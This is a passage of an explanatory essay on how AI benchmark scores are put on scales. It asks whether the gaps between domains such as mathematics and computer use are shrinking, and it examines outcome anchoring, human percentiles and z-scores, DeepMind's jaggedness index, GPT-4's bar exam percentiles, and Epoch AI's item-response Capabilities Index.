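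This is encouraging for many findings, but less so for comparisons of size. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that even mildly curved rescalings could change the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income by a factor of ten. Asking whether one domain gained more than another is inherently a comparison of size. AI research also has no counterpart to their experiment, so nobody knows how much curvature is plausible for a benchmark.

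Evaluators can still report how much curvature a conclusion can withstand. In the running example, the narrowing disappears at k = 1.2. If computer use had ended at 80% instead of 60%, the raw gap would have fallen from 40 points to 15, and the narrowing would have lasted until k reached about 2.3, where a point at 90% is worth around four times a point at 30%. Log-odds would also have shown a narrowing, from 1.79 to 1.56, although the chain measure would still have shown the gap widening. A conclusion that holds on all but one of the scales in the table deserves more confidence than one that reverses under slight curvature.

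Kaiser and Lepinteur also give an exact test for results that no common rescaling can reverse, and it can be applied to AI domains with several benchmarks each. The test uses the share of each domain's benchmarks on which the frontier score exceeds a pass mark, such as 40%, calculated at both dates and for every possible pass mark. If the difference between the two domains' shares never grows from the earlier date to the later one, and shrinks at some pass mark, the average gap narrows under every f. The running example fails this test. At a pass mark of 40%, only mathematics passes at the earlier date and both domains pass at the later one, so the difference disappears. At 80%, neither domain passes at the earlier date and only mathematics passes at the later one, so the difference grows.

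The remaining difficulty is deciding which curves are reasonable. Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability can settle this. A score has to be linked to what the test measures, and that has to be linked to what people care about. The order of the scores carries over even if these links are loose, but the distances between scores carry over only if both links are close to exact, as they are when a stopwatch times a sprinter.

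Lewis applies this to measures that look better than a percentage. Chess players' Elo ratings translate into odds of winning, which have a true zero and meaningful ratios. The same method works for benchmarks if each question counts as an opponent. This is the best case for log-odds, since a model that scores 50% has twice the odds of one that scores 33%. But these are the odds of answering that benchmark's questions correctly, and they are as loosely linked to mathematical ability as the raw score is. Even in chess the link is imperfect. The best programs never lose to people, which would make their odds infinite, but it would be strange to conclude that they are infinitely better at the game. Accuracy at predicting text has the same weakness as human reaction time, which has exact units but is only loosely connected to intelligence.

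Lewis grants that people can often tell which of two gaps is larger, for instance that the United States is further from North Korea in how democratic it is than Iceland is from the United States. Such judgements can rule out some absurd scales. But they get much weaker when the gaps are similar in size or different in kind, as with whether Singapore or Serbia is more democratic. Comparing progress in mathematics with progress in computer use is hard for both reasons. Asking experts which improvement was larger would also mean asking them for the verdict the scale was supposed to supply.

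### Anchoring scores to an outcome

One can express test scores in terms of a later outcome that they predict, instead of looking for the true scale of ability. Bond and Lang credit this approach to the economists Flavio Cunha, James Heckman and Susanne Schennach, who in 2010 tied children's test scores to adult outcomes. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2013) replaced each test score with the average number of years of education that children with that score in that grade went on to complete. A gap of 0.8 then means that the test scores predict a difference of 0.8 years in schooling, and this means the same in kindergarten as in seventh grade.

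At first, the anchored gap seemed to grow, from 0.55 years in kindergarten to 0.71 in seventh grade in mathematics, and from 0.20 to 0.54 in word reading. But the tests for the youngest children are noisy, so their scores predict little about their future. Anchoring therefore pulls all their predictions towards the average, which makes early gaps look too small. After Bond and Lang corrected for this using each child's results on an earlier test, the gap went from 1.24 years to 0.89 in mathematics and from 0.64 to 0.68 in word reading. The margins of error are wide, and Bond and Lang conclude that the gap is roughly constant. The pattern was similar when they converted years of education into the earnings typical of them.

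So anchoring gave an answer that order alone could not, although the answer depended on the correction for noise. It also changed the question to one about the gap in predicted education. A constant gap doesn't mean that nothing after kindergarten matters, because the prediction already includes the effect of the worse schools that children with low early scores may go on to. The choice of anchor matters too. In their earlier paper, Bond and Lang point out that anchoring to wages and anchoring to the logarithm of wages give different scales, and that choosing between them is a judgement about welfare. On the first scale, an extra $10,000 counts the same for everyone, while on the second an extra 10% does.

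For AI, *AI benchmarking has a y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several quantities with more natural units than a benchmark score, such as how much faster people work with AI than without it, the profits that AI agents earn, and what customers will pay. Lewis similarly writes that money perhaps "stinks the least". The price of a better model shows what the improvement is worth to buyers, though it may not show how much more capable the model is.

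Anchoring scores to labour cost can change whether the gap between mathematics and computer use shrinks or grows. Suppose an AI system attempts every task, and a person checks each result and redoes the failures by hand. Let p be the AI's score and c the cost of checking, as a share of the cost of doing the task by hand, and ignore the price of the AI. The saving is p − c, or zero if that is negative, because nobody would use the system at a loss. If checking is free, the savings equal the raw scores, and the gap falls from 40% of labour cost to 35%. If checking costs 30%, the saving rises from 30% to 65% in mathematics and from zero to 30% in computer use, so the gap grows from 30% to 35%. The direction changes once checking costs more than a quarter of what it costs to do the task by hand.

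An anchor of this kind is useful because people can argue about c using evidence of how long checking takes, but they have no comparable way to measure the distance between 60% and 95%. Checking time may also differ between domains. A computer can verify some mathematical proofs automatically, while a person may have to look through a spreadsheet cell by cell. If so, each domain needs its own conversion from scores to savings, which the data would determine.

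The calculation expresses savings as shares of the cost of human work, and using dollars per task would give a very different result. If people charge $100 to solve a mathematics problem and $1 to do a short computer task, and checking is free, the gap grows from $59.80 to $94.40. Almost all of that reflects the difference in what people charge for the two kinds of work. As AI improves, the market price of work it does cheaply may also fall. The dollar gap could then shrink because mathematics had become cheap, even if no model had improved at using a computer.

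An anchor also assumes that a benchmark score reliably predicts the outcome, but so far the connection seems loose. According to Lewis, the length of software tasks that AI models could complete rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026. Over roughly that period, studies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, went from finding that AI slowed programmers down by about 20% to finding that it sped them up by about 20%, with many caveats. Programmers may have taken some of the early benefit as less tedious work rather than faster work, or companies may have needed time to build good tools around the models. In either case, the same score could have a different economic value a year later.

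Bond and Lang's problem with noise would also arise. If the first benchmark in a domain predicts economic results poorly and a better one later replaces it, anchored scores will bunch together at the earlier date and spread out at the later one. The domains would seem to draw apart because the tests had improved. To correct for this, Bond and Lang needed repeated tests of the same children and records of how long they eventually stayed in school. The equivalent for AI would be data on what many models of different strengths achieved at real work in each domain, collected in the same way at both dates.

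## What does scoring AI against a human population show?

People can take most of the tests that AI models take, so evaluators can compare a model's score in each domain with human scores. There are three common ways to do this. In the table, x is the model's score on a test, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores.

| Normalisation | Formula | Human data required |
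|---|---|---|
| Percent of human baseline | 100 × x / μ | one typical score |
| Human percentile | percentage of people who score below x | every person's score |
| Human z-score | (x − μ) / σ | the average and the standard deviation |

### Percent of a human baseline

Stanford HAI plots eleven benchmarks on one chart by expressing each AI score as a percentage of a human baseline. In 2025, the best models were at or above the baseline on older tests of image classification and language understanding. They had reached or come close to it on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, but were still below it in software engineering and computer use.

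The chart is easy to read, but it would look different if it showed errors instead of scores. The best models of 2025 scored 56% of the human baseline in reading clocks, where they made about 5 times as many errors as people. In computer use they scored 92% of the baseline and made about 1.2 times as many errors.

The highest possible value also differs between tests. A perfect score is 138% of the human baseline on OSWorld but only 111% on the clock test. A model that made no mistakes on either test would appear 27 points better at using a computer than at reading clocks, only because people find the computer tasks harder.

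The result also depends on which human score is used as the baseline. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) reports how 1,729 people did on its 800 public puzzles. On the harder half, people solved 47.8% of the puzzles at the first attempt and 64.2% within three attempts. At least one of the ten or so people who tried each puzzle solved it in 98.8% of cases. A model that scores 75% is therefore at 157% of the human baseline if the baseline is one attempt by a typical person, 117% if it is three attempts by a typical person, and 76% if it is the best of about ten people on each puzzle.

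### Percentiles and z-scores

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose scoring AI systems by percentile against people. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and a large sample of people, under the same conditions, and calculate an overall score for each person and system in each faculty. A system's profile would show the percentage of people it outperforms in each faculty.

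Unlike a raw score, a percentile does not change under monotone rescaling. If a model beats 84 people out of 100, it still beats the same 84 after all the scores are squared or converted to log-odds, because the human scores are transformed in the same way as the model's. This holds even if each test is rescaled differently. Percentiles therefore avoid the need to correct each test for guessing and faulty questions, provided that these affect people and models alike.

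However, the spacing of percentiles is again a choice. Suppose that AI rises from the 84th to the 99.9th human percentile in mathematics and from the 16th to the 69th in computer use. The gap between the two domains falls from 68 percentile points to 31. If human ability follows a normal curve, AI has moved from 1.0 standard deviation above the human average to 3.1 above it in mathematics, and from 1.0 below to 0.5 above in computer use. In standard deviations, the gap grows from 2.0 to 2.6.

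The results differ because most people are near the middle of a normal curve. Going from the 50th percentile to the 69th means overtaking 19% of people but moving only half a standard deviation. Going from the 99th to the 99.9th means overtaking less than 1% of people but moving three quarters of a standard deviation. Percentile points work well for measuring how many people AI outperforms, but poorly for measuring how much it has improved, especially once it has overtaken nearly everyone. AI's score in standard deviations keeps rising in that range, but using this unit assumes that the normal curve is the true scale of ability, which we can't confirm from how people rank.

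A z-score calculated directly from test scores has a different weakness. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive constant doesn't change it, but nonlinear rescaling can. For example, if three people score 20%, 50% and 80% and a model scores 95%, the model's z-score is 1.8. Converting the scores to log-odds raises it to 2.6, although the model outscores all three people either way.

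A z-score measures distance from the human average in units of how much people differ from one another, which has no fixed relation to how hard a skill is or how much it matters. On the clock test, the best model scored 40 points below the human average. Its z-score would be −2 if the standard deviation among people were 20 points, but −4 if it were 10 points. A shortfall in a skill that almost everyone has can therefore produce a very large negative z-score, while the same shortfall in a skill that few people master gives a smaller one.

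### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues build their jaggedness index from z-scores. For each task i, they calculate the model's z-score and clip it, so that any value beyond a limit C counts as C. They suggest C = 3. The clipped score is

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

The index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across the N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

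J = √(Σ(z′ᵢ − z̄′)² / N)

J lies between 0 and C. It is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a model can be much worse than people at everything and still count as perfectly smooth. Subtracting an earlier model's J from a later one's shows whether models are becoming more or less jagged.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two earlier Google models and two tests. The tests are AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest with 15 problems, and ARC-AGI-1, which they use to represent visual reasoning.

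| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (problems solved) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| J | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. J falls by 0.60, mainly because visual reasoning improved by about 1.5 standard deviations and mathematics by only 0.3. Morris and colleagues conclude that Gemini's abilities became smoother in this simplified case. They offer it as an illustration of the method, not as evidence about AI in general.

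From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, raw scores rose from 88% to 95% in mathematics and from 41% to 75% in visual reasoning. The gap between the two domains narrows on all seven scales that gave conflicting results for the invented scores, including log-odds and chains of tasks. The ratio of error rates, however, barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 59% of the visual puzzles and 12% of the mathematics problems, a ratio of 4.9, and Gemini 3 Pro failed 25% and 5%, a ratio of 5.0.

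The tests' ceilings will also push J down as models improve. A perfect score is 2.50 standard deviations above the human average on AIME and 1.57 above it on ARC-AGI-1, so a model with perfect scores on both tests would have a J of 0.47, however different its underlying abilities were. Because J must approach 0.47 as both scores approach perfect, a further fall from 0.91 would be weak evidence that models' abilities had become more even.

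Clipping has a similar effect on tests with higher ceilings. Suppose a model scores 4 standard deviations above the human mean in one domain and at the mean in another, and its successor scores 10 above in the first and 2 above in the second. J doubles from 2 to 4 without clipping, but falls from 1.5 to 0.5 if scores are clipped at 3. Once the leading domain passes the limit, further progress there no longer counts, so any improvement in the other domain makes the model look smoother.

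Morris and colleagues acknowledge the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human standard, such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile (2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations above the average), which would make it easier to interpret but still discard differences between superhuman scores. They also mention the median absolute deviation as an alternative that is less sensitive to extreme values.

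### The people behind the averages

The two human averages in the Gemini example come from very different groups. Only students who have done well in an earlier contest can take AIME. LeGris and colleagues recruited adults for the ARC study through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The example therefore compares the models with strong young mathematicians in one domain and with ordinary internet users in the other.

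Another problem is that the standard deviation for ARC-AGI-1 measures how much the puzzles differ in difficulty, not how much people differ. LeGris and colleagues calculated the share of people who solved each of the 400 harder puzzles, and 22.8% is the standard deviation of those 400 shares. Morris and colleagues infer that a model scoring one standard deviation below the mean is in the bottom 16% of people, but that doesn't follow.

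The study does give some information about how much people differ. Each participant received five random puzzles from the harder half. Of the participants, 33.8% solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none, which implies a standard deviation of at least 33 points between participants. Part of this spread is luck, because five puzzles is a very short test and some participants left before finishing. The figure therefore overstates differences in ability, but it can serve as a rough alternative to 22.8.

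The next table shows J recalculated with this figure, and then with a general adult population in place of the AIME contestants. The adults' mean of one AIME problem solved and standard deviation of half a problem are invented, but most adults would probably solve very few of the problems.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.50 | 0.91 | smoother |
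| Standard deviation of 33 points on ARC-AGI-1 | 1.35 | 0.98 | smoother |
| General adults on AIME, clipped at 3 | 2.01 | 1.26 | smoother |
| General adults on AIME, no clipping | 12.7 | 13.0 | more jagged |

Correcting the ARC figure makes the fall in J smaller but can't reverse it, whereas changing the mathematics sample can. Gemini 3 Pro solved about one more AIME problem than its predecessor, a gain that is small relative to the spread among contestants but large relative to the spread among people who mostly solve none. Without clipping, J rises if the reference group's standard deviation is below about 0.7 problems. With clipping, both models reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, so J falls regardless of how much their mathematics improved.

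### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A model's percentile can depend heavily on the group of people it is compared with, as a controversy over GPT-4's bar exam score shows. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers. It scored 298 out of 400, with 158 points from multiple-choice questions and 140 from essays. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compared those scores with four groups of people. The table gives GPT-4's approximate percentile in each.

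| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays | Gap between sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90 | 95 | 69 | 26 |
| July test-takers | 68 | 86 | 48 | 38 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 79 | 42 | 37 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 | 54 |

GPT-4 does best against the February group because most people who take the exam in February have failed it before. Martínez considers first-time test-takers a fairer comparison, and considers people who passed the exam fairer still if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers.

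The last column, which shows the gap between the two sections, is more relevant to unevenness. The gap more than doubles from the first row to the last, even though the model's answers and scores are the same in every row. When the comparison group changes from the February group to first-time test-takers, the gap grows from 26 percentile points to 37, but it shrinks slightly in standard deviations, from about 1.15 to 1.0, if both groups' scores follow normal curves.

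The choice of reference group can also change whether the spread seems to grow or shrink from one model to the next. Among July test-takers, GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, was at about the 7th percentile in multiple choice and the 0th in essays. Compared with people who had passed, it was at the 0th percentile in both, which made it perfectly even, while GPT-4 was very uneven by the same standard. Early AI looks even against a demanding group because weak models rank at the bottom in every domain. The same happens to later AI when the group is undemanding, because strong models outperform everyone in every domain.

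Martínez's percentiles are estimates, because the exam's administrators don't publish any. For the February and July groups, he used older score tables from Illinois. For the other two groups, he assumed a normal curve and derived its width from published score distributions and pass rates. He also questions GPT-4's essay score, because the lawyers who graded the essays had no official marking scheme or training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays the model had written. In his own tests of the multiple-choice section, GPT-4's score depended on the prompt. With a minimal prompt, it was equivalent to about 150 out of 200, or the 64th percentile of first-time test-takers. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it was about 164, or the 87th percentile.

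Burnell and colleagues would avoid some of these problems by using one reference group for all ten faculties. They propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary school, because many real tasks require knowledge people acquire through education. Using the same kind of people for every faculty would remove the mismatch in the Gemini example, and using the same sample at every date would keep the standard from changing.

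Percentiles still don't show how far a system exceeds the best people. The most even profile that Burnell and colleagues describe in percentiles is a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. Such a system might be barely ahead of the best people in one faculty and far beyond them in another. They caution that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability, and that the highest score in a sample is hard to estimate reliably. Several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, also lack good tests, so the framework is still mostly a plan. Another approach treats human groups as additional test-takers in a statistical model that places people and AI on one scale.

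### The ten-domain profile in *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from a century of test results. A model earns up to 10 points in each domain by showing that it can do specified kinds of task, and 100 points in total would count as AGI. A domain score is closer to a percentage of a human baseline than to a percentile, because the paper doesn't place models within a distribution of human scores.

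| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, but whether the spread grew depends on the statistic. The range rose from 8 points to 10 and the standard deviation from 2.7 to 3.1, while the median absolute deviation fell from 2.5 to 2 and the coefficient of variation from 0.99 to 0.55. If we instead count the points each model is missing, the coefficient of variation rose from 0.37 to 0.73.

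The rise in the standard deviation depends on one domain, long-term memory storage, where both models score 0. Without it, the standard deviation is almost the same for GPT-4 (2.7) and GPT-5 (2.6). Leaving out any other single domain still gives an increase. Scores therefore became more uneven from GPT-4 to GPT-5 largely because most abilities improved while long-term memory did not. Whether this counts as a trend in AI as a whole depends on whether long-term memory deserves a tenth of the weight. *A Definition of AGI* gives every domain equal weight to favour breadth and acknowledges that other weightings would be reasonable.

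The scoring is also coarse. The reasoning score, for example, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding other people's states of mind, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback. GPT-5 gets all of them except 2 of the induction points and the adaptation point. Graders have to judge whether a model can do each kind of task, and *A Definition of AGI* says to expect somewhat different totals from different graders. A change of 0.4 points in the standard deviation is small for scores this imprecise.

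The floor of 0 hides differences between weak domains. GPT-4 scores 0 in four of the ten domains. The version tested could not process images or sound at all, but it could attempt the reasoning tasks and failed them. If it had been much closer to passing in reasoning than in vision, the profile would not show it. Without the visual and auditory domains, the standard deviation still rises, from 2.6 to 3.4.

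The cap of 10 has a larger effect on comparisons over time. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so a later model with much stronger mathematics would still get 10 points for it. If the scale had no cap and GPT-5's mathematics deserved 20 points, the standard deviation would have risen from 2.7 to 5.2 instead of to 3.1.

Because scores are capped at 10, a model that scores 10 in every domain has a spread of zero, even if its mathematics is far beyond any person's and its vision is only as good as an ordinary adult's. The cap makes sense for this definition of AGI, which requires only that a system have the abilities of an educated adult.

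## Can one statistical model put every domain on the same ability scale?

Item response theory, which many researchers use for children's test scores, can put pupils on one scale even if they sat different tests. AI researchers can use it the same way to compare models tested on different benchmarks. The resulting ability scale is attractive for comparing domains because it has no ceiling at 100% and doesn't require human scores. But the scale's unit also comes from the statistical model, and the way it is set hides lasting differences in how fast AI improves in each domain.

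### From one parameter to two

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model. Each test-taker has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty d on the same scale. The probability of a right answer is

P = σ(θ − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

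Rearranging the formula shows that θ − d is the log-odds of a right answer, so one extra unit of ability adds 1 to the log-odds on every question, easy or hard. As in Lewis's comparison with chess ratings, the unit has a definite meaning, but only as a change in the odds of answering questions like these correctly.

Real questions differ in how sharply they separate strong test-takers from weak ones. The two-parameter model gives each question its own slope α, also called its discrimination:

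P = σ(α(θ − d))

One unit of ability now adds α to the log-odds of a correct answer, where α might be 2 on one question and 0.5 on another. Letting α vary fits real tests better, but a unit of ability no longer has the same effect on every question.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, in which C is an AI model's capability and D is a benchmark's difficulty:

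score = σ(α(C − D))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML tests machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI is the set of grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues gave to people.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
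| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The same ten-point rise in capability adds 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other.

Most models have taken only a few of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method links the benchmarks through models that took more than one of them. For example, suppose all slopes are 1. Model A scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a medium one, so it is 2 units above the easy test and 1 unit below the medium one, and the tests are 3 units apart. Model B scores 50% on the medium test and 12% on a hard one, so it is level with the medium test, 1 unit above model A, and 2 units below the hard test. Model A never took the hard test, but it is 3 units below that test and should score about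 5% on it.

The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index includes 41 benchmarks. Each benchmark enters as a single score, so the choice of benchmarks acts as a set of weights here too. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though every answer stayed the same.

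Researchers have to set the zero and the unit of the scale by convention, because the scores can't determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions the same, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues gave one old benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. The published index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so on this scale it is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

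In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the ECI to a Bayesian version, which estimates a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single best one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason. A model's published score is now the mean of its range, with a 90% interval around it. The two anchor models' scores have no uncertainty, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. To qualify, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about ability.

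The Bayesian version also gives each benchmark its own noise level and models that noise with a beta distribution, which doesn't allow scores of exactly 0% or 100%. Epoch AI therefore records a perfect score as 99.9%. This choice affects the results, according to *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026). The likelihood of a score near 100% depends on the logarithm of its distance from 100%, so recording a perfect score as 99% or 99.99% instead could shift the estimates.

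### Unequal speeds disappear into the slopes

In a hypothetical example, mathematics and computer use each have one benchmark. The log-odds of success rise by 2 a year in mathematics and by 1 a year in computer use.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, log-odds | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Mathematics, score | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Computer use, log-odds | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
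| Computer use, score | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Capability C in a one-dimensional fit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A one-dimensional model fits these scores perfectly if both benchmarks have a difficulty of 1, the slope is 2 for mathematics and 1 for computer use, and capability rises by 1 a year. Under this model, AI improved equally in both domains, and the mathematics benchmark is more sensitive. But the scores fit equally well if both benchmarks have a slope of 1 and mathematical ability grew twice as fast as computer-use ability.

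The yearly rise in log-odds equals the slope multiplied by the yearly growth in ability. Scores determine only this product, so no number of additional scores can separate the two. If we added ten mathematics benchmarks, each would get its own slope, and all ten slopes would be twice their true values if mathematical ability had grown twice as fast as the model assumed.

Sometimes the higher slope is correct because the questions on the test are about equally hard. Distinguishing this from fast progress requires outside evidence, such as how hard people find the questions. Setting every slope to 1 would make mathematics appear to improve twice as fast, but it would also make log-odds the common unit by assumption. Log-odds are only one of the seven scales that led to conflicting conclusions about the four invented scores.

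A one-dimensional fit can reveal a change in how fast domains improve relative to each other. If the mathematics log-odds began to rise by 4 a year while computer use continued at 1, no fixed pair of slopes would match both periods, so the change would appear as prediction errors. These errors disappear if a new mathematics benchmark replaces the old one just as the speed changes, because the fit can give the new benchmark a slope of 4.

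### What the mathematics, software and cyber indices can show

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but its *Domain-specific ECI* warns against comparing their long-term trends. To calculate a model's mathematics index, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates the model's capability from its mathematics scores alone, if it has at least two. The general fit sets those slopes so that progress on each benchmark matches progress in general capability. The indices therefore all rise at about the same overall rate, even if the domains progressed at different rates. In the invented example, both domain indices would go from 0 to 3, with no gap between them at any date.

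The cyber index needs an extra step because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI first fits a joint index with 34 additional cyber benchmarks, then follows the same steps as for the other domains, so the same warning applies.

A domain index shows how a model compares with other AI models. If a model has a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155, it does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. The indices can also show a sudden jump in one domain, or a company's models going from unusually weak to unusually strong in it. Comparisons within a domain are safer because they require only one scale. For example, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, scores about the same in cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven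 months earlier.

The spread among a model's domain indices is therefore a poor measure of unevenness at the frontier. If every AI model is weak at computer use, the fit treats the computer-use benchmarks as difficult, and a typical model looks equally capable in every domain. ReLE's adjustment for difficulty has the same effect. The spread still shows how models specialise relative to one another. Ho and colleagues found, for instance, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a software benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken.

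### The curve determines the intervals

Even within one domain, distances on the ability scale depend on the choice of the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% and a rise from 73% to 88% each correspond to 1 unit of ability. If ability instead increased in a straight line with the score, the second rise would correspond to about two thirds as much ability as the first.

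The available data don't show which curve is right. Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, against 86.4% for the logistic curve, and they judged that the two predicted scores left out of the fit similarly well. Yet if the mathematics and computer-use tests in the running example have the same slope and difficulty, the straight line amounts to the raw-score scale and the logistic curve to the log-odds scale, and those scales give different answers about whether the gap narrowed.

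Lewis argues that the intervals depend on an even stronger assumption, that all benchmarks have the same curve apart from being shifted or stretched. He doubts this, since real benchmarks only roughly follow an S-shape. Without that assumption, the method becomes something like Mokken scaling, which assumes only that higher ability never lowers the expected score. Bond and Lang's argument about children's reading tests then applies to AI benchmarks too, and we can tell from the data which model is better but not by how much.

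The choice of curve hardly matters for some purposes. Lewis calculates that models' ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their simple ranking, so a chart of overall progress looks much the same with a different curve. But the curve does affect small differences between intervals, and these can determine whether a gap between domains grew or shrank.

Lewis is more worried about changes in the tests. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability grew by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Around that time, AI companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and many new benchmarks appeared for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as high, on average, as older ones. He suspects that "general capability"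 increasingly came to mean the skills that reasoning models are best at, and that this made progress look faster.

Lewis calls this far from conclusive. The newer tests may really be more sensitive, and the fit may underestimate the slopes of older tests because most models now score near the ceiling on those tests. Faster progress in mathematics and coding than in other domains could also produce steeper slopes, for the reason given above. The slopes alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

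### Epoch AI's case for a linear scale

Epoch AI's *FAQ* takes the opposite view of the intervals and describes the scale as linear. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150, so a change in the slope of the trend shows that progress has sped up or slowed down. The *FAQ* adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI. For example, when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

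The index is linear in the sense that equal steps in ECI always add equal amounts to the log-odds on a given benchmark. Whether people find equal steps equally impressive is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed. Ho and colleagues found that capability increased roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, with an R² of 0.85. This supports using the index as a predictor, but taking the logarithm was itself a choice of scale. Their estimates also put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 1.0, whereas many people found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the estimates for early models are unreliable, or that GPT-5 impressed people less after the many notable models released since GPT-4. Either could be true, but if people's impressions are unreliable, they can't be used to confirm that the scale is linear.

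### Four abilities instead of one

No single ability can describe people and AI models together. In a set of human baselines from 2026, average people score 77% on the ARC-AGI puzzles and 99.9% on a visual physics test, while skilled people from other fields score 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions with four options each. Many AI models do very well on the science questions and badly on the puzzles. A single scale would have to rank people above these models to fit the puzzle scores and below them to fit the science scores.

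In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the index to four abilities for this reason. They treated nine groups of people as additional test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts, including two groups of high-school students. Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄, and each benchmark has four positive weights, a₁ to a₄, which determine how much each ability counts. With a difficulty d and a guessing floor g, such as 0.25 for four options, the expected score is

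g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Because the formula adds the abilities, a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires every ability at once, but its estimates did not converge. A compromise between the two converged only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

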